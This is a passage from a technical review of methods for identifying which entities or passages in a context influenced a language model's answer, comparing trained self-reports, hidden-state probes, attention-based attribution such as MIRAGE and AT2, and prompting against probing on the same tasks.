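Zhou and colleagues built such a predictor by training a classifier on only the question and the suggested answer. They scored it by how often it ranked a random case in which the suggestion influenced the answer above a random case in which it did not. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, the classifier scored 0.78, where guessing gives 0.50. Adding the trained model's own report raised the score to 0.87, so the report contained information that the classifier had not extracted from the question. When the classifier's input also included whether the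 suggestion was correct, it scored 0.91, and the report added only 0.03.

They also asked the untrained models whether they knew the answer to each question, on the theory that suggestions influence a model when it doesn't know the answer. On the two larger question sets, among answers that agreed with the suggestion, these replies predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.56 to 0.66, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for CREDIT. The CREDIT reports therefore reflect more than the model's confidence that it knows the answer. However, the untrained models had to reply without reasoning, while the CREDIT models reasoned first and may have worked out the answer for themselves.

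A useful control, currently missing, would be to train a second model on Qwen's labels and show it Qwen's questions, reasoning and answers. If the second model predicted influence as well as Qwen does, Qwen's reports could be explained without assuming special access. Li and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but their explainers saw only the question and the hint.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of a copy's advantage comes from shared tendencies. They trained models to predict the results of activation patching, such as inserting hidden states from a prompt about Rome into the prompt "Paris is the capital of". Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's results exactly in 54.1%. A version of Qwen trained without seeing the inserted hidden state was exactly right in 59.9% of cases, so more than half of Qwen's lead over Llama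 did not depend on seeing that state.

The labels record what a model usually does across reruns, so they reward general prediction. In two of the false attributions that Zhou and colleagues examined, the reasoning did follow the supplied information, but most reruns reached the same answer without it. A report that was true of that one response therefore counted as an error. Zhou and colleagues claim only that their models' reports are accurate, not that the models introspect, and a report can be accurate without drawing on the computation behind the answer.

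### From words to entities

None of these studies trained a model to report which entities in a text had influenced its answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) came closest. It trained a model to name the word that mattered most to its classification of a short text, as measured by leave-one-out removal. A report counted as faithful if redacting the named word changed the classification.

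For the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2, an open model, the share of faithful reports rose from 0.14 to 0.26 on tweet sentiment and from 0.19 to 0.28 on news headline topics. Training on correct classifications alone gave 0.14 on tweets and 0.10 on headlines. The smaller version's share fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on headlines. These scores look low partly because a single word often can't change the result. On a sample of tweets, even the words found by the removal search changed the result only 30% of the time.

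A model trained only on tweets also improved slightly on headlines, by 0.04. Many of the words it most often named correctly in headlines were entities, such as Iraq, Putin and Google. But a prominent name in a headline is easy to guess, and the model had to name only one word, so the test could not measure omissions.

Applying CREDIT to entities would take more compute because each entity needs its own reruns. A text with ten entities would take 40 reruns instead of four. The influence rule would also have to change for entities that point to no answer. If most of the influential entities in the training data were themselves answers, like Tallinn, the model might learn to name the answer and ignore linking entities like Corvane, much as training on suggestions taught Qwen3-8B to ignore search results.

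## Reading relevant entities from internal states

Prompting and training both rely on what the model writes about itself. If the model is open, a researcher can instead examine the numbers it computed while producing the answer.

### How a model represents the entities in a text

The model reads "Delph Systems" as several tokens, so it has to work out which tokens form one name. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, trained a small network to recover these groupings from the hidden states of an unmodified language model. For tokens i and j with hidden states zᵢ and zⱼ, the network computes a matching score

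mᵢⱼ = cos(W_Q zᵢ, W_K zⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. The network combines the scores within a phrase with information from the phrase's last token and the token after it. The output is the probability that the phrase mentions an entity.

The version for a one-billion-parameter Llama model has 274,000 parameters and reads only layer 6. It found 92.6% of the annotated mentions in 13 benchmarks it was not trained on. Only 23% of the phrases it picked were in the annotations, which Morand and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks' narrow definitions of an entity. When GPT-4.1-mini judged phrases from two of the benchmarks, precision rose to about 92%, but recall against these new labels was only 71% and 68%. The paper's headline figures of 93% recall and over 90% precision therefore come from different sets of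 labels.

A tool like this could supply the candidate list for a removal test, but it can't identify which candidates matter to a question that comes after the text.

Models also have to keep track of which facts belong to which entity. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this with short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a shared tag, called a binding ID. In their account, the hidden state for a country a in the k-th pair is the sum f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. The person's hidden state has a matching tag, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his.

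To test this, they estimated b(1) − b(0) by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country's hidden state and subtracted it from the second's, which should link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text.

| Change to the hidden states | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
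|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors instead of tags | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags reverses the answers and swapping both restores them, which is strong evidence that the model uses the tags. Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different one. Their texts were short and artificial, so the result may not extend to long documents.

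Researchers can use binding to test a link without changing any words. If the Corvane text described a second firm founded in another city, a researcher could swap the two cities' tags and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the answer depended on the link between Corvane and Tallinn, not just on the presence of both names.

The model then has to copy the name into its answer. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 names in five short templates. They let the position that produces the answer attend to the name only within a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers. It did when the window was at either of two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Blocking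 attention to the name in either group caused the most failures.

They also stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the answer position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates, it often gave a wrong name or none, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". An entity can therefore affect the answer partly through the other words in the prompt, and a method that measures only the information the answer position gets directly from the name will miss this effect.

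### Building a probe

A researcher could build a probe for influential entities in four steps.

1. Choose a token and a layer, such as the last token of each name at layer 16, and save the hidden state h.
2. Run removal tests and label each entity 1 if removing it changed the answer and 0 if it did not.
3. Fit a vector w and a number b so that p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to the label.
4. Measure accuracy on texts that the probe did not see during fitting.

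Suppose h has two dimensions, rather than the thousands it has in a real model, and fitting has so far produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For Tallinn, with h = (2, 1), the score w·h + b is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

| Entity | h | w·h + b | p | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Delph Systems | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 |
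| Corvane | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.70 |

The loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, so it is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss, and here most of the adjustment is due to Corvane.

The fourth step matters because a linear probe on d-dimensional hidden states can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to d + 1 examples. If a model has 4,096-dimensional hidden states, perfect accuracy on 4,000 training examples would not be evidence that those states encode which entities were relevant. The test texts should also cover different subjects from the training texts, or the probe can score well by memorizing which names tended to matter.

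The first step is difficult because, when the question follows the text, the hidden state e at a name contains nothing about the question. Adding the hidden state q from the end of the prompt and fitting the score w₁·e + w₂·q + b does not solve this, because w₂·q is the same for every entity in the text, so the ranking of the entities depends only on w₁·e. A probe that ranked Tallinn above Riga would still do so if the question were changed to "Where is Oskar's bakery?"

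The question can change how entities are ranked if it comes before the text, or if the score multiplies the entity's state e by the question's state q, as in eᵀMq with a learned matrix M. Attention heads already compute scores of this form, so they are a natural starting point for methods that identify a place in the text.

### Telling context from memory

The best-developed probes for the source of an answer make a simpler distinction, between answers the model read in the context and answers it recalled from training. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one of these sources should be possible for each answer. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three named entities per passage. They counted an entity as known if the model could produce its name, without being shown it,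 from any of three prompts: a dialogue, a direct question, or the passage cut off just before the name.

For known entities, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention from the passage, so the tested model had to recall the name. For unknown entities, GPT-4o-mini left the name in and removed a different entity, so that both sets of passages had something missing. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The battle took place in the reign of", which the tested model completed. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

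Three probes were trained on the hidden states. The simplest used only the final layer. The second used a weighted average of all layers, h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ, and learned the weights αₗ along with the linear classifier's parameters w and b. The third replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. The training and test examples came from separate sets of Wikipedia pages. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "context" and "memory".

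| Hidden state | Final layer | Weighted layers | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the answer | 0.84 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Last token of the entity in the answer | 0.85–0.90 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |

Combining layers helped a lot, but the neural network added only about one point. The most useful layers were in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording reveals part of the answer but not most of it.

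AttriWiki's two classes differ in more than the source of the answer. In the "context" examples, the name appears in the prompt and the model can't produce it from memory, while in the "memory" examples the reverse is true. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a repeated name or a familiar one. Brink and colleagues tested the weighted-layer probe, without retraining it, on questions that separate these possibilities, most of them from SQuAD, whose passages contain the answers.

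| Prompt | Expected source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer, relevant passage (SQuAD) | context | 92–99.6% "context" |
| Question with no passage (WebQuestions) | memory | 95.5–99.6% "memory" |
| Known answer, unrelated passage | memory | 92% "memory" |
| Unrelated passage that contains the answer's name | memory | 72% "memory" |
| Known answer, relevant passage | either | 87% "context" |

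The first two rows, the paper's main test on outside data, are weak evidence because each dataset has only one correct label. A probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would score 100% on both. The third row rules out that explanation, and the last row rules out a probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer.

The fourth row, for Llama alone, is the hardest test. The probe's accuracy fell, so it probably responds partly to repeated names. The neural-network version's accuracy fell to 54%. But the 28% may not all be mistakes. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant words in a context become more probable as answers, so the unrelated passage may have influenced the answer in some of those cases.

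A better test uses prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, because the answer then shows whether the model relied on the prompt or its training. On these prompts, the AttriWiki probe scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for a probe that Tighidet and colleagues had trained on such conflicts. Scores varied by subject. For Mistral, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.84 on geography but 0.37 on corporate facts such as who owns a product, which AttriWiki hardly covers. These results probably indicate performance in ordinary use better than the 0.96 on AttriWiki's own test set.

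Brink and colleagues also compared error rates between answers that the probe classified as coming from the expected source and those it classified as coming from the wrong one. When the model needed its memory but apparently relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more common, which would raise a 20% error rate to 34%. When the model needed the passage but apparently relied on memory, errors were about 30% more common. The probe's classifications define the mismatches, so part of the link could arise because the probe misclassifies hidden states when the model is unsure. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

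The probe's main limitation for entity attribution is that it doesn't distinguish one entity in the context from another. The Corvane text is invented, so the probe should output "context" for any answer about it, whether the model took the answer from Tallinn or misread the sentence about Riga. The probe is still useful alongside a removal test. If deleting "Berlin" leaves an answer unchanged and the probe outputs "memory", the model more likely learned the fact in training than read a second copy of it somewhere in the text.

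### Passages the model saw in training

The source of an answer is hardest to identify when the context repeats something from the training data. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem by trying to detect whether a supplied passage had been in the training data. They ran each model with and without the passage and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved along one direction per layer. The resulting 10 to 23 numbers per passage provided most of the detection signal, and a logistic classifier used them to classify the passage.

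The study tested nine models on 250 Wikipedia passages, treating the half from before March 2017 as training data and the half from after February 2018 as new. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random training passage gets a higher score than a random new one, so guessing gives 0.50. The classifier scored 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on how probable the model found the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Shuffling the labels reduced the classifier's score to 0.50, and matching the two groups by topic changed it by at most 0.06.

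Whether the classifier detects training data is less clear. The two groups of passages also differ in date, and matching them by topic doesn't remove that difference. On another dataset, MIMIR, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the groups coming from different sources, but that should make them easier to tell apart. On a third dataset, where membership depended on which collection a book belonged to, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.97.

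Yu and colleagues stress that even a perfect detector of training data would not show where an answer came from. A model can still read a passage that it could have recalled from training. At best, the method could flag passages for which a removal test is likely to miss the model's use of the text.

### Pointing to a place in the context

Three other methods score individual tokens in the context. A researcher could score an entity by adding up the scores of the tokens in all its mentions.

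*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method with two steps. The first step finds the tokens in the answer that depended on the context. For each token, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Matton and colleagues did for concepts, to measure how much the model's predictions differ with and without the context. It keeps the tokens with unusually high values, by default those more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

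In the second step, MIRAGE looks for the source of each of those tokens. Suppose the model answers "Tallinn" with the context and would have said "London" without it. MIRAGE computes the gradient of p("Tallinn") − p("London") with respect to the vector of each context token, to estimate how much that token affects the choice between the two cities. It keeps the tokens with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents they belong to.

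In a test on short answers in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human annotations 83% of the time, or 87% after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. A separate model that checks whether a document supports a statement agreed with the annotations 84% of the time, using machine translation. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with prompting the model to cite its sources as it wrote, and graded both with the support-checking model.

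| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | citations by the model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | citations by the model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's clearest advantage is in recall, partly because the two models left 54% and 62% of their sentences without a citation. Both are small models from 2023, and newer models follow citation instructions better.

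All these scores measure whether a document supports a claim, although MIRAGE is meant to find which documents influenced the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr was asked about alarms in libraries and wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. One supplied document said that entering a code stops the siren of a home security system after it has gone off. The model and the support checker both cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the keypad and the code very probably came from that document, which the model had misread. If so, MIRAGE missed an influential source. Removing the document and seeing whether the answer changed could have tested this.

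AT2 comes closer to measuring influence because it learns from removal tests. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that attention heads differ in how much they reveal. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ × Attnₕ(s)

where Attnₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the answer, and the sum covers every head in every layer. Suppose one head gives Tallinn 0.60 and Riga 0.05, and a second gives Tallinn 0.05 and Riga 0.60. Simple averaging ties them at 0.325. If removal tests show that only the first head is informative, AT2 might learn coefficients of 2 and 0.1, and the scores become 1.2 for Tallinn and 0.16 for Riga.

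To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, deleted a random half of the context 32 times for each, and chose the θ values that best predicted the changes in the answer's probability. This one-time step takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterward, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 uses less compute in total after about 2,000 answers.

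On four datasets, AT2 predicted the effects of new removals about as well as methods that run many removals for each answer, and better than gradients or average attention. It worked nearly as well when it was trained on a general collection of instructions instead of examples from the task. The tests covered single tokens as well as sentences, so AT2 may also work for entities. However, it only counts attention from the answer itself, so it may underestimate the influence of a name like Corvane that affects the answer mainly through other words.

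A single attention head can even be enough to identify the relevant entities. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for circuits, the small sets of components a model relies on for a task. They gave a model a question and a text in which they had changed the answer, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York. They then replaced one component's output at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. About ten attention heads accounted for most of the model's ability to answer from the text. Answering from memory involved more than 30 heads, with little overlap between the two sets.

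One of the ten heads concentrated its attention on the answer's words in the text. The resulting method, AttnAttrib, attributes each word in the answer to the sentence this head attends to most. Its attributions matched the reference evidence better than the sources the model named when asked, whether in the same reply or afterwards. For longer answers, deleting AttnAttrib's top-ranked sentences also lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those chosen by other methods.

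The head has an important flaw as a measure of influence. Basu and colleagues found that it still attends to the place in the text where the answer should be, even when the model ignores the text and answers from memory. The head therefore seems to show where an answer is available, not whether the model used it. It also points to the answer itself, so in the Corvane example it would probably identify Tallinn but miss Delph Systems and Corvane.

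### Information that the model may not use

This head illustrates the standard objection to probing, which is that a model may not use the information its internal states contain. Two checks test for other problems with probes, but neither shows that the model uses the information. The first is a control task, in which a researcher gives each name a random label and keeps that label the same wherever the name occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising names, so if it does almost as well on them as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The second is to train classifiers on the text alone, as Brink and colleagues did on AttriWiki, to see whether the labels can be predicted from the wording.

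Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention. In the two-dimensional example, Tallinn has h = (2, 1) and a score of 2. Subtracting 0.8 × w, or (1.6, −0.8), moves h to (0.4, 1.8), where the score is 0.8 − 1.8 − 1 = −2 and p falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The researcher then lets the model continue from the altered state and checks whether it still answers "Tallinn". A random change of the same size serves as a control, as it did in the binding experiments. If only the change along w alters the answer, the model uses something in that direction. If neither change alters it, the information may be unused, or the model may have another copy at a different token or layer.

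To test whether a model relies on a signal when answering, an experiment has to measure changes in the model's answer. Yu and colleagues instead measured their classifier's AUC, which dropped by as much as 0.41 when they added noise to blocks of layers. They describe this as causal evidence, but it shows only that the signal passes through those layers on its way to the classifier, not that the model relies on it when answering. When they replaced single hidden states instead, even the classifier's AUC changed by less than 0.01.

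Basu and colleagues took questions that a model had answered from memory and increased its attention to the answer's position in the text, in the main layers of the context circuit. The model then answered from the text 92% of the time. Those layers can therefore bring in an answer from the context, but attention from the single head doesn't prove that they did so in a particular case.

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe reads. If its scores correctly predict what happens when a researcher removes entities from the text, they show which names mattered, whatever the scores are based on. AT2 passes this kind of removal test for tokens and sentences. But a signal that the model doesn't use may stop predicting influence when the texts change, much as the AttriWiki probe failed on corporate facts, so removal tests have to include texts like the ones on which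 people will use the probe.

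## Prompting and probing compared on the same items

No study appears to have asked a model to name the relevant entities in a text and also probed its hidden states for them on the same questions. The closest comparisons use documents, passages, types of request and steps in a transcript instead of entities. The probe usually does better, often by a wide margin, but in several of these studies much of the margin may come from how the researchers set up the comparison.

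### Two early comparisons

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' written judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to words. To find out which verb a model predicts after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can read off the probabilities of "are" and "is", or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same result if a model could report its own predictions perfectly, but they gave different results for the six models tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The probabilities were generally at least as good as the written judgements, and the two agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the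 knowledge.

Their direct measurement needed no labelled training data, so it avoids the main objection to later comparisons with trained probes. But a single run of a model doesn't produce a probability that its answer depended on Corvane, so dependence on an entity can't be measured directly in the same way.

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used probes to find the part of a context that holds the answer. In one task, the model received 100 pairs of random 128-bit keys and values and had to return the value for a given key. In the other, it received 30 documents, only one of which answered the question. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token to predict the position of the right pair or document. The best layer's classifier was more accurate than the model's own answers, wherever the target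 was in the context. For the keys, it was almost perfect even when the model gave the wrong value, a pattern the researchers called "know but don't tell".

The prompts never asked for the position, though. The model had to copy a long random string or answer a question, while the classifier only had to choose one of 100 or 30 positions. A model can find the right document and still misread it, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and using it are different abilities. But they found that the model answered correctly more often when the target was in a position where the probe's accuracy peaked at an earlier layer. This could mean that finding the document early helps, or that some positions are harder for both the probe and the model.

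### When a prompt does as well as a probe

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) compares prompting and probing on two ranking tasks. In the rhetorical task, the model gets a phrase from one of Augustine's Latin sermons and has to find other phrases built on the same pattern. In the narrative task, it gets a short story and has to find others that illustrate the same proverb. Scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right candidates come first.

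| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, best probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between phrases, no model | 0.98 | not tested |

The fivefold gap on the rhetorical task may exist because the probe had information about position that the prompted model largely lacked. Parallel phrases tend to stand close together, so ranking candidates by distance alone beats the probe, as the last row shows. Hidden states can carry information about position, but the prompts listed 20 candidates in random order to hide it. This explanation is simpler than that of McGovern and colleagues, who take the gap as a sign that the small model encodes the pattern but can't use it when asked.

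Prompting matches the probe on the narrative task, but the prompted Llama models did no better than random ordering on either task. They put a right candidate above a wrong one only 45–49% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering. The score of 0.18 on the rhetorical task is also what random ordering gives when one of 20 candidates is right. The probes ranked different pools of candidates, so it is hard to say whether the narrative probe beat guessing. The larger models could do both tasks from a prompt, and on the narrative task they did far better than the probe on the small model.

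Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested whole passages. They paired each trivia question with a supporting passage, a misleading version of that passage, and an unrelated passage. To make the misleading version, they replaced every mention of the answer with a wrong one, much as in a swap test. They then asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each passage and without any.

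Their internal measure uses no trained probe and subtracts a score for reliance on parametric knowledge from a score for reliance on the context. The context score is the similarity between the hidden states of the answer and those of the context tokens that got the most attention. The parametric score measures how much the model's feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, change its prediction. The table shows how often each method gave the correct passage a higher score than the alternative, using the better of two prompts for each model.

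| Correct passage compared with | Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage | prompt | 21% | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Misleading passage | internal measure | 86% | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Unrelated passage | prompt | 94% | 68% | 80% | 89% |
| Unrelated passage | internal measure | 86% | 91% | 90% | 71% |

In the first comparison, the prompts score worse than guessing, partly because ties count as failures. A model that states a confidence of 95 with both passages produces a tie, while the internal scores will hardly ever tie. The prompts also asked for the model's confidence rather than whether the passage had influenced its answer, and there is no obvious reason for stated confidence to fall when a model takes a planted name from a misleading passage. In the second comparison, prompting beat the internal measure for two of the four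 models.

The same paper compares prompts with classifiers trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer given without a passage is correct. On multiple-choice exam questions, the classifiers did better for all six models. On trivia, stated confidence did better for two of the six. For Llama 3 8B, stated confidence ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier.

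### Finding the step that went wrong

The comparison most similar to entity attribution comes from research on AI agents. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read transcripts of tasks that several language models had worked on together, each adding steps, and that ended in a wrong answer. The models had to name the earliest step whose error made the run fail. The study tests whether models can find a relevant item in a context, but it doesn't test self-report, because the models were judging a transcript rather than their own answers.

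The transcripts came from the Who&When benchmark, in two sets that average 9 and 29 steps per transcript. The researchers tested seven small open models with three kinds of prompt. The first showed the whole transcript at once, the second went through it step by step, and the third asked for the responsible agent and then the step.

For the probe, they saved the hidden state at the last token of every step and labelled it 1 if that step caused the failure and 0 otherwise. They trained a linear classifier on these states, giving extra weight to the failing steps because each transcript has only one. On a new transcript, the classifier scores every step and picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how often each method identified the right step. It also includes an intervention called grafting, described below.

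| Model | Short: best prompt | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Long: best prompt | Long: probe | Long: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.81% | 36.51% | 38.10% | 10.71% | 25.00% | 28.57% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.63% | 44.44% | 33.33% | 17.86% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.29% | 47.62% | 30.16% | 7.14% | 28.57% | 10.71% |
| Llama 1B | 20.63% | 36.51% | 34.92% | 3.57% | 21.43% | 21.43% |
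| Llama 3B | 22.22% | 46.03% | 34.92% | 7.14% | 28.57% | 25.00% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.29% | 42.86% | 23.81% | 3.57% | 17.86% | 21.43% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.11% | 44.44% | 22.22% | 7.14% | 21.43% | 17.86% |

The probe beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations. The paper doesn't state the size of its test sets, but its percentages are multiples of 1/63 for short transcripts and 1/28 for long ones, so the sets probably had 63 and 28 transcripts. If so, for Qwen 7B, the best prompt was right on 9 of the short transcripts and the probe on 30. On the long ones, the prompt was right on 2 and the probe on 8. The difference on the short transcripts is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences in the table amount to one or two transcripts. The paper's text and table also disagree in places. For example, the best prompt for Qwen 1.5B on short transcripts scores 15.87% in the text and 20.63%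 in the table.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the step-by-step prompt to five frontier models, whose hidden states are not available for probing. These models scored 43–52% on the short transcripts and 25–39% on the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short set at 52.38%, only three transcripts more than the best probe on the small models. With the same prompt, no small model scored above 11% on the long set. This seems to contradict the paper's claims that larger models don't reliably do better and that the frontier models are only modestly ahead on long transcripts. Prompting a more capable model apparently works about as well as probing a weak model's hidden states.

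Naming the responsible agent is closer to naming an entity than giving a step number is. On this task, the probes were right 54–75% of the time and the best prompts 21–64%. With Qwen 7B on the long transcripts, however, the best prompt was right in 18 of 28 cases and the probe in 17.

Some of the probe's lead may come from the choice of layer. Zheng and colleagues tested the hidden states at two points in every layer, 56 in total for Qwen 7B, and they don't say what data they used to choose the one they reported. If all 56 probes had a true accuracy of 35% and made independent errors, the best would still score about 49% on 63 transcripts by luck. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors, and it couldn't explain the whole gap between 14% and 48%.

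The probe could also have learned from its training labels that failures tend to occur early in a run, or in the steps of a particular kind of agent, which is information a prompted model is not given. A classifier given only the text and position of each step would show how well such patterns alone predict where failures occur.

### Grafting

A probe locates the step but doesn't change the model's answer. Grafting is meant to carry that location into the output, using attention heads instead of the probe.

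1. At the last token of the prompt, add up the attention that each head pays to all the tokens of each step. A head votes for the step with the highest total. Keep up to five heads whose votes most often match the true failing step in the training transcripts. These are the locator heads.
2. Find up to five heads that contribute most to the step number the model actually gives, whether or not it is right. These are the writer heads.
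3. On a new transcript, take the step with the most votes from the locator heads. If they vote 4, 4, 7, 4 and 2, the result is step 4.
4. For each writer head i, compute the direction vᵢ that most raises the model's score for "4", and change the head's output zᵢ to zᵢ + β(‖z‖/‖vᵢ‖)vᵢ. Here ‖z‖ is the size of the combined output of all heads in that layer, and β sets the strength of the push. The model then gives its answer.

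Grafting identified the right step more often than the best prompt did in all 14 combinations, raising Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.29% to 30.16% on the short transcripts. The gain on the long ones, from 7.14% to 10.71%, amounts to one transcript. The results for identifying agents are mixed. Grafting did worse than the best prompt in three of the 14 combinations, and it cut Qwen 7B's accuracy on long transcripts from 64% to 32%.

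Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models already had the knowledge and failed to express it. That may be right, but a strong enough push towards "4" would make a model answer "4" even if the vote were random. Two controls would help. One is to score the locator heads' vote on its own, without changing the model. If the grafted answers merely repeat the vote, grafting is a second classifier, built from attention, and the model only displays its result. The other is to inject a random step and test whether the model is harder to push towards it than towards the correct step. Grafting also uses labels, because the researchers chose the locator heads by how often they matched the true step.

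The method could be adapted to entities by summing a head's attention over all mentions of a name. The locator heads might then point to names the model never used, as sometimes happened with the head that Basu and colleagues found.

### Making the comparison fair

A trained probe has usually learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while a prompted model gets a few at most. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, provide the best evidence of how much this matters. The task was to classify requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. They chose which layers to probe using separate validation data and tested every method on the same 920 requests. They counted a classification as correct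 only if all three properties were right.

| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 68.0% |
| Classifiers using only the text | 1,600 | 83.3–86.0% |
| Probes on hidden states | 1,600 | 94.0% |

The best text classifier, which doesn't use Llama, scores 18 points higher than the prompt, while the probes score 26 points higher. So about two-thirds of the gap can be explained without reference to what the model knows, and only the remaining 8 points might reflect its hidden states. The prompt had only four examples, too few to cover the eight possible combinations of properties. Most errors with the prompt were about whether a request needs outside information, which depends partly on where the researchers drew the line. Choo and colleagues say that the gap applies to this one prompt and does not show that the models could never express the labels.

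The hidden states did add some information beyond the text. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions "Current Stock" but also states the number wanted, the probes scored 60% and the text classifiers 36–39%. For other properties, hidden states may add very little. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that they predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

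The paper's explanation is that a model must encode its own choices somewhere, such as whether to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. By this reasoning, influential entities should be easier to find in hidden states than relevant ones, because influence depends on the model's own processing. But influence is defined by what happens in another run with the entity removed, and the model need not encode that result in the original run.

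Probes also have the advantage that training sets their threshold. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each entity, and its probability of "yes" is 0.99 for Tallinn and 0.80 for every other name. With a threshold of 0.5, it will name them all and get a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A threshold of 0.9 would give a perfect score. A fair comparison therefore has to use these probabilities and set the threshold on labelled data, as it does for the probe.

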